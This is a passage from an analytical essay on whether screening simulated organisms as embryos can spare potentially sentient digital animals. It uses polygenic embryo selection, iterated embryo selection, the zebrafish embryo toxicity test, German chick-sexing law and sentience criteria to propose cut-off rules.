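The drop is larger for education because parents influence it through more than the genes they pass on. Suppose people with a certain variant read more to their children. Their children do better at school and tend to carry the variant, so it gets a positive weight in the score even if it does nothing in the child. Comparing siblings removes this effect because they grew up with the same parents. Selzam, Ritchie and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing Within- and Between-Family Polygenic Score Prediction*, list two other causes: differences in ancestry that happen to go with differences in the trait, and people's tendency to have children with similar partners.

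A programmer could avoid some of this by raising every simulated animal in the same surroundings. But if the animals care for their young or pass on a territory, a score fitted across families will partly measure good parenting. The safest check is to test whether the score can rank siblings, as these human studies did.

Screening for one trait can also change others. Carmi Lab notes that genes associated with higher IQ are also associated with a higher risk of anorexia and autism. In a simulated population, such a side effect could make the surviving animals' lives worse, and nobody would notice unless they were measuring it.

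### Polygenic screening in 2025 and 2026

More recent estimates for IQ are about twice as high. Two online essays with very different attitudes to the technology, *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* and *How to Make Superbabies*, both estimate a gain of about 6 points from choosing the best of ten embryos. That implies a correlation of about 0.37 between score and IQ, close to what Karavani and colleagues said would double the gain. The first essay adds that when the same person takes an IQ test twice within 30 days, the results differ by 8 points on average.

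Companies have offered embryo scores for disease risk since 2019, but there is little evidence from children born after such screening. In 2025, *Foretelling the Future* described the practice as experimental and said most of its data came from models. In 2026, *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care* reported that it was still not standard care and that professional societies considered it unready. The oldest of these children can't be much more than six, so it will be decades before anyone can check the predictions for most adult diseases.

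In the models, a mild screen that discards only the embryos with very high risk scores hardly reduces the risk of a disease influenced by many genes, whereas choosing the embryo with the lowest score can reduce it a lot.

### Breeding several generations as cells

All of these methods still need an adult between one generation and the next. Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, considered a way to remove it. They expected embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years. Their figure for the best of ten embryos, as *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) reads their table, was a gain of 11.5 IQ points. This is what one gets by multiplying 1.54, the average for the best of ten, by an assumed spread of 7.5 points among siblings, so it assumes a perfect score. The much larger gains would come from *iterated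 embryo selection*:

1. Read the DNA of a batch of embryos and choose the best.
2. Take stem cells from these embryos and turn them into eggs and sperm.
3. Combine the eggs and sperm to make new embryos.
4. Repeat until the changes are large enough, then let an embryo develop.

Shulman first described the procedure in this form in 2009, according to the EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection*. Bioethicists soon discussed it too. Sparrow (2013) noted that scientists could take human cells through several generations in the laboratory to study inherited disorders, and Murphy (2013), in *Genetic generations*, considered generations that would live only in vitro.

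Livestock researchers call their version *in vitro breeding*. The breeder makes embryos from excellent parents, grows a line of stem cells from each in a dish, scores the lines by their DNA, and makes eggs and sperm only from the best. *Livestock embryonic stem cells for reproductive biotechniques and genetic improvement* estimates that a generation of cattle would take three to four months this way, compared with about two and a half years for ordinary breeding. In one simulation described in *Advances in porcine stem cell research and their applications in agriculture*, the method produced about 100 generations of Holsteins in 25 years, while genomic selection alone produced ten.

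For someone worried about suffering, this is almost exactly the proposal. Ninety-nine of those hundred generations could pass without a calf, and every reject would be an early embryo or a dish of cells. But one step is missing:

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Make embryos in the laboratory | Routine in cattle and people |
| Score their DNA | Possible in cattle and people |
| Grow stem-cell lines from embryos | Achieved in cattle and people |
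| Turn stem cells into working eggs and sperm | Achieved in mice, with live young, but not yet in livestock or people |
| Run the full cycle repeatedly | Apparently not achieved in livestock or people |

The hard part is meiosis, the cell division that halves the number of chromosomes, which takes a long time in large animals. According to the porcine review, published in 2026, methods for making livestock eggs and sperm are still under development. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Lab-Made Gametes Take Center Stage* reports from a workshop that getting human precursor cells to continue maturing was a major obstacle.

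A simulation has no such obstacle, since a program can mix and mutate two genomes without growing either parent. But keeping the score accurate is still a problem. *Revolutionize livestock breeding in the future* claims that two-month generations would make yearly progress 15 times as fast as ordinary genomic selection, but only if everything else, including accuracy, stays the same. Accuracy would probably fall, because if a cow takes two and a half years to produce useful data and a generation of cells takes three months, the data will always be about ten generations old. A program can avoid this loss by pausing until it has new data, but that takes time and requires running some simulated organisms to maturity.

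### What the score costs, and what it can't value

Suppose that accuracy is multiplied by √0.5 each round, as it is for pedigrees. If the strictness of selection and the genetic variation stay constant, the first five rounds produce 82% of the progress the score could ever produce. A programmer would then do well to breed about five generations as genomes alone, grow a new sample to maturity, and refit the score.

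Whether this spares animals depends on the size of that sample. If the score starts with an accuracy of 0.8 and the program keeps the best 10 of 10,000 genomes each round, five rounds would gain about 7.6 standard deviations. The program from the earlier example, which grew 100 animals per generation without any screen, would need 4.4 generations and about 440 animals for the same gain. So the marker score spares animals only if fitting it takes fewer than 440 mature animals, unless the extra generations would take too long. Fitting the score for human height took about 700,000 people. A simulated animal might need far fewer, because a programmer can control its surroundings and read its whole genome without error, but a complex trait may well need thousands.

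In the three-marker example, selection can go no further than an animal with two copies of A, two of B and none of C, which scores 560 kg. Once every embryo has that score, the breeder can't use it to choose between them. Further progress would have to come from new mutations, which the score leaves out because no recorded animal has carried them. Cattle breeders can work for decades with the variety already in their herds, but someone evolving a complex nervous system from a simple one needs many changes that have never existed, and has to grow some of the animals that carry them to learn what each change does.

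## Fish embryo tests and chick sexing in the egg

Cattle breeders score embryos to speed up breeding. Toxicologists test chemicals on fish embryos, and hatcheries remove male chicken embryos before they hatch, at least partly to spare animals. The law limits how old the fish and chicken embryos may be.

The fish test matches only part of the early-screening proposal. Toxicologists use a chemical's effect on embryos as an early score to predict its effect on grown fish, but they don't choose which embryos should grow up. Hatcheries do choose among embryos, although they look for a very simple trait, sex.

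### Testing a chemical on embryos

Regulators want to know how poisonous pesticides and many other chemicals are to fish. In the standard test, technicians keep young or adult fish in water containing the chemical for 96 hours to find the concentration that kills half of them (the *LC50*). Paparella (2021) reports that this test used about 34,000 to 50,000 fish in Europe between 2015 and 2017, or 45% to 60% of the fish and amphibians in environmental toxicity tests.

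The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which publishes standard test methods for regulators, adopted an embryo version in July 2013 as Test Guideline 236. The current instructions are in the OECD's *Fish Embryo Acute Toxicity (FET) Test* (2025):

1. Technicians collect newly laid zebrafish eggs from at least three breeding groups and mix them.
2. Within 90 minutes of fertilisation, they put the eggs into water containing the chemical. They normally use five concentrations, each no more than 2.2 times the one below it.
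3. With a microscope, they pick out fertilised eggs that are dividing normally. Within three hours of fertilisation, they place 20 eggs from each concentration on a plate, one to a well, along with four eggs in clean water.
4. Every 24 hours, they look for signs of death. The egg may have turned milky white. The embryo may have failed to form somites, the blocks of tissue that become muscle and backbone, or its tail may still be stuck to the yolk. From 48 hours on, they also check for a heartbeat.
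5. They count an embryo as dead if it shows any one of these signs.
6. After 96 hours, they calculate the LC50.

If 3 of 20 embryos die at 2 milligrams per litre, 10 of 20 at 4 and 18 of 20 at 8, the LC50 (the concentration that kills half the embryos) is about 4 milligrams per litre.

Technicians also keep one plate of embryos in clean water and most of a second plate in a known poison, to check that the batch is healthy and sensitive. A test with five concentrations therefore uses 168 embryos. The result is valid only if at least 90% of the embryos in clean water survive and at least 30% of those in the known poison die.

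### Why the test ends after four days

The European Union's *Directive 2010/63/EU* (2010), still in force, protects animals in scientific research. It covers fish larvae once they feed independently instead of living on their yolk. It also covers mammal fetuses in the last third of their normal development, but it doesn't list bird embryos.

The directive gives no age at which feeding begins. EURL ECVAM (2014), the EU's reference laboratory for alternatives to animal testing, cites a 2012 European Commission decision that counts zebrafish as research animals from five days after fertilisation if they live in water at about 28 °C. The embryo test ends after four days and uses slightly cooler water, so the EU does not count the 168 embryos as research animals. Norecopa's *EU Directive 2010/63/EU on the protection of animals used for scientific purposes* also describes day 5 as the common choice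 for zebrafish, but notes that EU law doesn't define the start of independent feeding more exactly.

Feeding is a practical place to draw the line because people can see it, but it doesn't correspond to any particular change in the nervous system. According to the OECD, a normal embryo already twitches from side to side after 24 hours. *Zebrafish Embryos and Larvae as Alternative Animal Models for Toxicity Testing* reports that by day 3 the embryo has some insulated nerve fibres and the beginnings of the barrier that keeps large molecules in the blood out of the brain. The test therefore spares feeding larvae and adults, but it still uses embryos with active nerves.

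### How well embryos agree with grown fish

Belanger, Rawlings and Carr (2013), in *Use of fish embryo toxicity tests*, collected 985 embryo studies and 1,531 studies of grown fish. After removing unreliable studies, they could compare 144 chemicals. EURL ECVAM gives the correlation between embryo and fish results as 0.9. For the 72 chemicals with 96-hour results from both kinds of test, the correlation was 0.95, and the best-fitting line was:

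log(embryo LC50) = 0.989 × log(fish LC50) − 0.195

For a chemical that kills half of the grown fish at 10 milligrams per litre, the formula predicts that about 6 milligrams per litre would kill half of the embryos. On average, embryos were slightly more sensitive than grown fish.

This correlation is higher than that of the best score for untrained neural networks, but largely because the chemicals' potency varied so much, over nine orders of magnitude. If the standard deviation of their fish LC50s was two orders of magnitude, then even with a correlation of 0.95, predictions of a chemical's fish LC50 would typically be off by a factor of about four. An error of that size hardly matters for telling a deadly pesticide from a mild solvent. But among chemicals whose fish LC50s all lie within a factor of ten of one another, it would reduce the correlation to only about 0.4. A screen in an evolving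 population faces the same difficulty once the candidates have become similar.

Tests on grown fish aren't very precise either. EURL ECVAM cites a search of an American database that found results for rainbow trout alone varied over three orders of magnitude. Belanger and colleagues found that embryo tests predicted the results for grown fish about as well as tests on one species of fish predicted the results for another. Some of the disagreement between embryo and adult results therefore comes from the adult tests, and a better embryo test couldn't remove it.

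The independent scientists who reviewed this evidence for EURL ECVAM in 2013 found no class of chemicals for which the embryo test was exceptionally bad, but they noted that some classes had few examples. Belanger and colleagues had fish results for only eight of the 22 pharmaceuticals that other researchers had tested on embryos.

One clear exception was allyl alcohol. Grown fish convert it into acrolein, which is much more toxic, but embryos don't, so the embryo test didn't detect the danger. When Klüver and colleagues (2014) made embryos produce more of an enzyme that breaks down alcohols, allyl alcohol became more toxic to them. The OECD now recommends also testing a chemical's breakdown products if they may be more dangerous than the chemical itself. That works when toxicologists know how adult fish break down the chemical, but they may have learned this only by studying adults.

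Some molecules are also too large to get through the *chorion*, the membrane around the embryo. Zebrafish hatch from it after two or three days, so a 96-hour test exposes them directly for at least a day, unless the chemical delays hatching.

### Why embryos survive some nerve poisons

None of the four signs of death shows whether an embryo's nerves work. Technicians count a paralysed embryo as alive if its heart beats, its tail is free and its somites have formed.

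Klüver and colleagues (2015), in *Fish Embryo Toxicity Test*, found that some chemicals were much less lethal to embryos than to adult fish, and that many of these chemicals act on the nervous system. A likely reason is that adult fish must keep moving water over their gills, so paralysis can suffocate them, while an embryo gets enough oxygen through its skin to survive without moving. Such a chemical may therefore damage an embryo's nerves as it does an adult's, without killing the embryo within four days.

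This kind of error can go unnoticed when the overall correlation is high. Only 21 of Belanger and colleagues' chemicals were pesticides for use on plants, and not all pesticides attack nerves. A few large errors among them would barely change a correlation based on 144 chemicals, but those errors would matter more than the correlation to someone making an insecticide.

Klüver and colleagues then measured how much the embryos moved. For the nerve poisons they examined, movement changed at concentrations close to those that kill grown fish. The embryos had also been reacting in the original test, which didn't record movement.

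Movement tests miss some nerve poisons, though. *Zebrafish Embryos and Larvae as Alternative Animal Models for Toxicity Testing* summarises large studies that used a library of 91 compounds. Behaviour tests detected more than 66% of the chemicals that harm the nervous system or its development, and up to 95% when the researchers accounted for whether the chemical could get into the animal.

These tests can also raise false alarms, so researchers need harmless chemicals for comparison. In *Utilizing Multiple Behavioral Endpoints to Identify Negative Control Chemicals*, researchers exposed zebrafish to nine chemicals with no reported effect on the developing nervous systems of mammals, then recorded how the larvae swam when the light changed. Six of the nine affected neither development nor behaviour. The behavioural result for the Parkinson's drug selegiline depended on whether the researchers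 analysed the average distance the larvae swam or 13 features of their movement.

The larvae in that experiment were six days old, so under the EU's way of counting they were already protected animals. Waiting for more behaviour to appear improved the early score, but it also took the test past the legal cut-off stage.

Researchers can measure some movements much earlier. *The sensitivity of the zebrafish embryo coiling assay* (von Hellfeld, Gade and colleagues, 2023) examines spontaneous tail movements as a way of detecting nerve poisons. These reflex-like movements occur in young embryos, so they suit a test that has to end before day 5. But the test can reveal damage only to nerve circuits that already exist. To find out whether a chemical interferes with a fish's ability to hunt or learn, researchers have to wait until the fish can do those things.

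### Whether regulators accept the embryo test

Germany has accepted a zebrafish egg test in place of the adult fish test for wastewater since 2005, according to EURL ECVAM. Acceptance has been much slower for individual chemicals. EURL ECVAM recommended in 2014 that companies use the embryo test where appropriate and that the EU include it in its rules for industrial chemicals, pesticides and veterinary medicines.

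The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) has been more cautious. It recommended a *weight-of-evidence* approach, in which a regulator considers embryo results together with other information about the chemical, as Moe, Madsen and colleagues explain in *A Bayesian Network tool for Predicting Fish Acute Toxicity* (2022). They built a statistical model that combines this evidence to give probabilities for how toxic the chemical is to grown fish. The German environment agency (Umweltbundesamt) had already supported work on the same problem, described in its *Development of an OECD Guidance Document* (2020).

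The adult test is still widely used. *Key Opportunities to Replace, Reduce, and Refine Regulatory Fish Acute Toxicity Tests* (2020) calls it the most widely conducted regulatory test of chemicals' environmental effects on vertebrates. The National Toxicology Program's *Fish Acute Toxicity* explains that companies in the United States typically have to test three species of fish to meet the Environmental Protection Agency's requirements. In 2025, the OECD updated its guidelines for both the adult and embryo tests so that laboratories could keep tissue samples from either one, according to ICAPO (2025), an international group of animal protection organisations.

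Twelve years after adopting the embryo test, the OECD had not withdrawn the adult one. In the EU, the embryo test can contribute to the evidence about a chemical, but it isn't a general substitute for the adult test. This limits how many fish it spares. If a regulator still asks for the adult test after seeing the embryo result, the company will have used 168 embryos in addition to the fish.

### Finding male chicks before they hatch

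Male chicks of laying breeds will never lay eggs and are unprofitable to raise for meat. Until 2022, German hatcheries killed about 45 million of them a year straight after hatching, according to *Nociception in Chicken Embryos, Part II* (Kollmansperger, Anders and colleagues, 2023).

A chick's chromosomes determine its sex from the start, but hatcheries can't see them through the shell. They use signs that appear as the embryo grows:

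1. The hatchery incubates all the eggs for several days.
2. It tests each egg. In hormone methods, a machine takes a tiny sample of fluid through the shell and measures a hormone that differs between males and females. In *spectroscopic* methods, it shines light on or through the egg and analyses the light that returns. This can reveal differences in the blood or, in some breeds, in the colour of the first feathers.
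3. The hatchery removes the eggs with male embryos and stops incubating them.
4. It returns the others to the incubator, and female chicks hatch after about 21 days.

The screen rejects about half the eggs. Among 280 embryos that Kollmansperger and colleagues sexed by examining their bodies, 144 were male and 136 female. To produce 1,000 hens, a hatchery has to hatch about 2,000 chicks without egg sexing, but only 1,000 with perfect sexing. Either way, it starts about 2,000 embryos, so the benefit of sexing depends on ending the development of half of them before they can suffer.

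Errors have different consequences for the two sexes. If a hatchery gets the sex of 1% of 2,000 embryos wrong, about ten females never hatch and about ten males do. The hatchery loses some hens, and it is left with male chicks that the screen was supposed to prevent and that it can no longer kill under German law.

### From the seventh day to the thirteenth

In June 2019, Germany's Federal Administrative Court allowed hatcheries to continue culling male chicks for a transitional period. According to the German parliament's research service, the court didn't want hatcheries to have to spend heavily on arrangements for rearing the chicks and then have to install egg-sexing equipment soon afterwards (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages, 2021).

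The Bundestag ended the transition with the *Gesetz zur Änderung des Tierschutzgesetzes* (2021), an act to amend the Animal Protection Act. It passed the act on 20 May 2021, banning the killing of domestic chicken chicks from 1 January 2022.

The government had also planned a limit for embryos, described in *Gesetz zur Änderung des Tierschutzgesetzes* (2021), an entry about the bill in the European Commission's database of national rules. From the seventh day of incubation, hatcheries would no longer be allowed to kill an embryo during or after egg sexing, either by intervening in the egg or by ending its incubation. The government told the Bundestag that, according to current science, a chicken embryo cannot feel pain before the seventh day.

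Hatcheries had no practical way to meet that limit. Committees of the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the German states, objected that the necessary methods were neither workable in practice nor ready for the market, according to a document on umwelt-online. Feather colour, for example, can't be used to sex an embryo on the sixth day if it has no feathers.

Parliament changed the limit in 2023. Since 1 January 2024, killing chicken embryos has been illegal from the thirteenth day of incubation, according to *Novellierung des Tierschutzgesetzes* (Hinsberger, 2024), a presentation by an official in a state agriculture ministry. Hatcheries may therefore remove embryos until the end of the twelfth day, more than halfway through incubation, instead of the sixth.

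The rules for embryos and larvae now look like this:

| Animal | Law | When protection begins |
|---|---|---|
| Fish in research | EU directive | When the larva feeds independently, usually counted as day 5 in zebrafish |
| Mammal in research | EU directive | At the start of the last third of normal development |
| Bird in research | EU directive | At hatching |
| Chicken in a hatchery that sexes eggs | German Animal Protection Act | On the thirteenth day of a 21-day incubation |

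The Animal Protection Act may change again. In February 2026, the German agriculture ministry (Bundesministerium für Landwirtschaft, Ernährung und Heimat) drafted further amendments, the *Entwurf eines Fünften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Tierschutzgesetzes* (2026).

### When a chick's brain becomes active

The new limit is close to the age at which researchers in Munich first recorded normal brain activity. Kollmansperger and colleagues published the results in September 2023 and hoped the findings would support new animal welfare laws. They used 361 embryos between 7 and 19 days old. They placed electrodes on the surface of the brain through a window in the shell and recorded the brain's electrical activity as an *electroencephalogram* (EEG).

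Clear activity began on day 13. The power of the slow waves rose more than a hundredfold (over 20 decibels) between days 12 and 13. The researchers analysed six embryos at each age, and their statistical result implies that all six 13-day embryos had stronger slow waves than any of the 12-day ones. Before day 13, the brain's signals were so weak that steady interference at 16⅔ hertz, possibly from a nearby railway's power supply, often showed up in the recordings.

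The boundary is less exact than this jump suggests. Slow waves had also increased by about 6 decibels between days 10 and 11, and earlier studies had put the start of EEG activity at day 11, 12 or 13. Kollmansperger and colleagues called the first day of incubation day 0, so their day 13 was the fourteenth day. If the law counts the first day as day 1, its limit falls about a day before the activity they found, but that margin may disappear if one of the earlier studies was right.

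The researchers also looked for *nociception*, the nervous system's detection of harmful stimuli, which can happen without conscious pain. They applied heat of 51 °C and electric pulses to the embryos but found no matching response in the EEG, even at 19 days, two days before hatching. This is weak evidence about whether younger embryos feel pain, because awake adult birds show EEG responses to such stimuli, and a sensitive enough method would be expected to detect them in embryos this close to hatching. Kollmansperger and colleagues suggest that the stress of the recording may have hidden a response, and that other parts of the brain may have responded.

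Two companion studies used other signs. *Nociception in Chicken Embryos, Part I* found changes in blood pressure and heart rate from day 16 after a harmful stimulus to the base of the beak. *Nociception in Chicken Embryos, Part III* found a response in the embryos' movements from day 15. A legislator could therefore defend day 13, 15 or 16, depending on which sign they considered most relevant. The thirteenth-day limit is the most cautious of these, but it leaves a smaller safety margin than the original rule did.

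### Why sex is easier to predict than behaviour

Sex is an unusually good trait for screening chicks early because nothing that happens later in the egg normally changes it. If the hatchery identifies a male correctly, it knows he will never lay eggs. Errors come from measuring hormones or light, and better equipment can reduce them. However, counting dead fish embryos more accurately wouldn't reveal which nerve poisons suffocate grown fish, because an embryo that doesn't need its gills can't die from losing the use of them.

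But sex, like a lethal mutation, can't be used to rank the candidates that pass. A breeder can score the females' DNA to predict which will lay the most eggs, but that prediction is much less certain.

In a simulation, a program could read a trait like sex from the genome, without waiting for hormones or feathers. The later German limit helps hatcheries because more signs of sex have appeared by the thirteenth day. It would help much less with a trait such as learning ability, because the embryo's brain only starts to show regular activity at about that age.

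## Where the cut-off would fall, and whether discarding before it prevents harm

A legislator who wants to protect chicken embryos can ask biologists on which day the brain becomes active. Nobody can give such a date for simulated animals, because they don't exist yet and could develop in many different ways. A programmer would have to decide what counts as evidence of sentience, then have the program check for it while each organism grows.

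### The markers biologists use

Birch, Burn and colleagues (2021), in *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans*, drew up eight criteria for judging whether an animal is sentient. Their work informed the British government's decision to protect octopuses and crabs. Schnell, Browning and colleagues, in *Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs*, explain that the first four criteria concern the nervous system and the other four concern behaviour. A program could look for all eight in a simulated organism, but most of them would require a working brain:

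| Criterion | How a program could look for it | What the neurons have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Pain receptors | Find sensors that signal only when something damages or threatens the body | Nothing |
| Brain regions that integrate information | Find neurons that receive signals from several senses | Nothing |
| Connections between the two | Trace the paths | Nothing |
| Painkillers change the response to harm | Dampen the damage signals and watch for a difference | Run briefly |
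| Trade-offs between harm and reward | Put food in a place that hurts, and vary the food and the harm | Run briefly |
| Flexible self-protection | Injure the organism and see whether it guards the wound | Run briefly |
| Associative learning beyond the simplest kinds | See whether it learns new ways to avoid harm | Run long enough to learn |
| Valuing painkillers when injured | Injure it and see whether it learns where to find relief | Run long enough to learn |

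Testing for the last five markers generally involves hurting the organism or threatening to. A programmer who used these tests to find out when embryos become sentient could cause the suffering that early screening is supposed to prevent. The program can check the wiring for the first three markers before switching any neurons on.

Birch and colleagues also grade the evidence of sentience by how many criteria they are highly confident an animal meets. Three criteria count as substantial evidence, five as strong and seven as very strong. True crabs meet five. On this scale, there would already be substantial evidence of sentience in an embryo with pain receptors, an integrating region and a connection between them.

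But a simulated organism can have a pain receptor, an integrating region and a connection between them and still be trivial. Suppose a swimmer's only three cells are a sensor that fires when its skin is about to tear, a light sensor, and a neuron that adds their signals. The neuron literally counts as an integrating region, but a crab's is much larger and more complicated.

*Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (Tomasik, 2014) describes the same problem with other markers. If self-reflection were the test of consciousness, a program could pass by checking a variable called "mood" and choosing to smile or cry accordingly. Tomasik suggests applying many tests at once and giving less weight to systems that pass by a trick. A programmer could also require a minimum size for the integrating region, but the animal evidence doesn't show what that size should be.

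Schnell and colleagues intend their criteria to support expert judgement, not replace it with an algorithm. A program that screens 10,000 embryos per generation has to use an algorithm, so the experts could only set its thresholds and examine samples.

The number of criteria an animal is credited with partly reflects how much research it has received. One version of Schnell and colleagues' article credits cuttlefish with four criteria, while another, *Sentience in cephalopod molluscs*, credits them with six. A simulation has an advantage here because a program can inspect all of a simulated embryo's wiring, so if it finds no path from the damage sensors to the rest of the brain, there is none.

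### Why the order of development can differ

Even in animals, the markers don't all appear at once. *Can insects feel pain?* applies the eight criteria to different life stages. Adult flies and cockroaches meet six, while some juvenile insects meet three or four. Some of this gap may be due to how little juveniles have been studied.

Sentience might also come and go during a life. *Modelling developments in consciousness within a multidimensional framework* gives the hypothetical example of a butterfly, whose body is almost entirely rebuilt in the chrysalis, without claiming that butterflies are sentient. If a simulated animal developed in a similar way, a programmer couldn't rely on discarding it at the chrysalis stage to prevent suffering, because the caterpillar might already have suffered. The cut-off therefore has to come before the markers first appear.

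An animal embryo has to stay alive while it grows, and it inherits much of its developmental schedule from its ancestors. Neither constraint applies to a simulated embryo, so a program could wire the brain before giving the body any senses, or build everything in one step, as HyperNEAT does.

A programmer could also connect the damage sensors last, so that the program could test a brain that was complete except for pain. But Schnell and colleagues point out that their criteria focus on pain because most of the research does, whereas sentience also includes feelings such as hunger, boredom and distress. A brain without damage sensors might still have those feelings.

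Mutations can change the order of development during a run. The legal limits for fish and chickens refer to a day of development, which works because members of one species develop on much the same schedule, but in an evolving population that schedule can change. In the soft-robot experiment of Kriegman and colleagues, rolling first appeared at the end of life, and in later generations it appeared at birth. A pain pathway could also shift earlier, so a limit that is safe for the first generation might be much too late for the hundredth.

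Lineages could also evolve in ways that bypass the rule. Suppose ordinary touch sensors began to signal damage by firing unusually fast. A program that searched for specialised damage sensors would find none and let the embryo develop further before scoring it. If the extra development made good candidates easier to recognise, selection would favour pain pathways that the program could not detect.

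### A sample cut-off rule

Because of these changes, a rule should refer to what has developed rather than how long development has taken. One possible version is:

1. Calculate the next growth step with every neuron switched off, so that the new wiring exists only as a list of numbers.
2. Search the wiring for three markers: sensors that respond mainly to damage, a group of at least 100 neurons that combines two or more senses and sends signals back to itself, and a path from the sensors to the group.
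3. If any of the three is missing, switch the neurons on only if the next growth step requires activity, and continue.
4. If all three are present, leave the neurons off. This is the cut-off stage. Score the embryo if that hasn't happened already, and either discard it or let it continue.
5. Count every organism that continues as an animal, and record how long it lives.

The figure of 100 neurons is arbitrary, but the requirement that signals loop back has some theoretical support. Edelman (2022), in *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI*, notes that according to integrated information theory, one of the main theories of consciousness, a network in which signals travel only forward cannot be conscious. A programmer who doubted the theory could drop this requirement, which would make the rule more cautious.

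For example, an embryo might grow damage sensors at step 5, an integrating group at step 8, and a path between them at step 12. After step 5, it needs spontaneous activity to organise its wiring. In a mutant, the path forms as soon as the group does. The cut-off then depends on how cautious the rule is:

| When the neurons must stay off | Cut-off in the original embryo | Cut-off in the mutant |
|---|---|---|
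| Once all three markers are present | Step 12 | Step 8 |
| Once there is an integrating group | Step 8 | Step 8 |
| Always | Step 5 | Step 5 |

If the rule had simply set the limit at step 12, the program would have run the mutant's brain from step 8 to step 12 with all three markers present. The middle version covers feelings other than pain. The strictest version allows no neural activity before the decision, but this leaves the program very little wiring to score.

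If growth doesn't require activity, caution doesn't mean giving up information, because all three versions let the program score the finished brain before switching it on. A programmer who can choose between two ways of growing a brain therefore has a good reason to prefer one that works without activity, provided it can produce the kind of animal the programmer wants.

### If no stage is safe, or none matters

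Tomasik doesn't think sentience switches on at a particular point. If it did, he argues, a completely unconscious mother and father must at some time have had a fully conscious child, although the brains of parents and children differ only slightly. He finds it more natural to suppose that sentience increases gradually with the number and complexity of the relevant operations a mind performs. He gives a very small moral weight even to simple programs that learn from reward and punishment, and adds that people who think consciousness is all or nothing should still allow some chance that such programs have it.

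On this view, any embryo with a working nervous system matters a little, and screening discards many embryos. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.3, the program discarded 9,900 embryos and spared 480 mature animals compared with making the same progress in one generation without a screen. If each discarded embryo counted for more than about 5% of a mature animal, screening would do more harm than good. If the programmer could have run extra generations instead, the screen would have spared only about 42 animals, and that threshold would fall to 0.4%.

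A few simple cells probably stay below both limits, but a half-grown brain that runs for days might not. Tomasik's argument concerns operations a mind performs, so it gives no obvious reason to worry about wiring that never runs. It therefore supports the strictest version of the sample rule.

Some philosophers think no stage matters because sentience depends on biology. John Searle argued that a computer simulation of a brain would no more be conscious than a simulation of a rainstorm would make anyone wet. If he is right, the mature simulated animals feel nothing either, and early screening only saves computing time. Edelman, by contrast, thinks everything relevant to consciousness is computational, so an artificial system could have it too.

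People who are unsure can act on the evidence without settling the theory. Birch and colleagues recommended protecting all cephalopods, including nautiluses, although they had high confidence in only one criterion for nautiluses. They reasoned that the law already protects all vertebrates based on research on a few species, such as laboratory rats. A programmer could similarly reason that if careful study of a few mature animals in a lineage gave strong evidence of sentience, their relatives should receive the same protection.

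This uncertainty matters little when choosing between growing 100 animals and growing 580 for the same result. Someone who is 90% sure that simulated animals feel nothing should still prefer 100, especially since the screen also saves computing time. The uncertainty matters more when deciding how early to set the cut-off. If an earlier cut-off lowered the correlation between early score and mature fitness from 0.5 to 0.3, the saving calculated above would fall from 19-fold to 5.8-fold. Extra caution about embryos would then mean growing more adults, which are more likely to be sentient.

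### Whether an embryo loses anything

Someone might object that a discarded embryo could have become an animal with a good life. If so, the screen spares the embryo nothing and deprives it of that life.

In *Artificial Suffering*, Metzinger (2021) assumes that only sentient beings have moral standing. He says that possible persons and unborn humans who are not yet self-conscious do not suffer. If he is right, an embryo that has never felt anything has no interests for the program to violate.

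The objection also applies too widely if it rests only on what might have existed. A program that makes 10,000 mutants of a genome could have made 10,000 different ones, and it seems absurd to say that running it wrongs all the organisms it never generated. A defender of the objection could reply that an embryo is already an individual, as many opponents of abortion believe about human embryos. But a simulation can easily save the embryo's exact state in a file, much as fertility clinics freeze embryos, and anyone who later thinks it should live can resume its development.

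Others might object because they think a world with more happy lives is better. They would first have to show that animals bred for testing and deletion have happy lives on the whole. Metzinger (2016), in *Suffering*, is pessimistic even about human experience. In a small pilot study, he and his colleagues had philosophy students' phones vibrate ten times a day for a week. Each time, the students decided whether they would want to relive in an afterlife the moment just before the vibration. On average, they wanted to relive about 31% of the moments. Metzinger doesn't regard these results as significant, and a life can be worth living even if most of its moments aren't worth repeating.

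### What happens to the survivors

Egan's objection still applies to the animals that pass the screen. Early screening reduces their number but doesn't improve any of their lives.

Having fewer animals does make it easier to treat them better. Suppose a programmer gives every animal that fails the test a full life in pleasant simulated surroundings instead of deleting it. In the example, the programmer would have to provide for about 90 animals per generation with the screen and about 570 without it. Metzinger describes a position with the same structure, in which people respect the right of self-conscious beings already born to exist but prevent new ones from being born. His example concerns biological beings, but there is no obvious reason to treat simulated ones differently if they are equally self-conscious.

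Such a promise would help only animals whose lives are good enough to continue. If evolution has produced an animal that is constantly hungry or in pain, keeping it alive would prolong its suffering. The programmer would have to relieve the hunger or pain, or end the animal's life painlessly. To limit suffering during the test, the programmer can also make it as short and mild as its purpose allows.

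### Whether cheaper searches lead to more suffering

If screening reduces the computation needed to evolve animals, people may run more searches. A 5.8-fold saving disappears if they run 5.8 times as many, and a 1.4-fold saving disappears if they run only 40% more. The effect would be worse if evolving intelligent animals were feasible only with screening, because none of those animals would have lived without it.

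Whether this happens depends on what people want. A researcher who needs one intelligent animal may stop after finding it. A company competing with others is more likely to use what it saves to look for a better one. Edelman warns that in a commercial setting, more effective technologies, even those with serious ethical flaws, displace less effective ones.

The remedy is to limit the number of organisms that go past the cut-off, and to set that limit before the run begins. Limiting the amount of computing wouldn't work, because a better screen would let the same computer raise more organisms to adulthood. But a limit on organisms restrains only people who accept it or have to obey it. Early screening will probably spread even if the limit doesn't, because it saves everyone money.

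### Whether a predictor would have to run the mind

A program that predicted exactly how an animal would think and behave over a year might have to calculate everything that happens in the animal's brain. If those calculations are what make the animal sentient, the program would contain the sentient animal it was meant to replace.

The danger depends on what the score has to predict. Early screening needs only a single number that predicts somewhat better than guessing, so it doesn't have to reproduce behaviour. A correlation of 0.3 already produces a useful saving. Cattle breeders predict milk yield by adding up the effects of DNA markers, which doesn't simulate a cow. SynFlow scores an untrained network by the strength of its connections, without coming close to simulating what the network will do after training.

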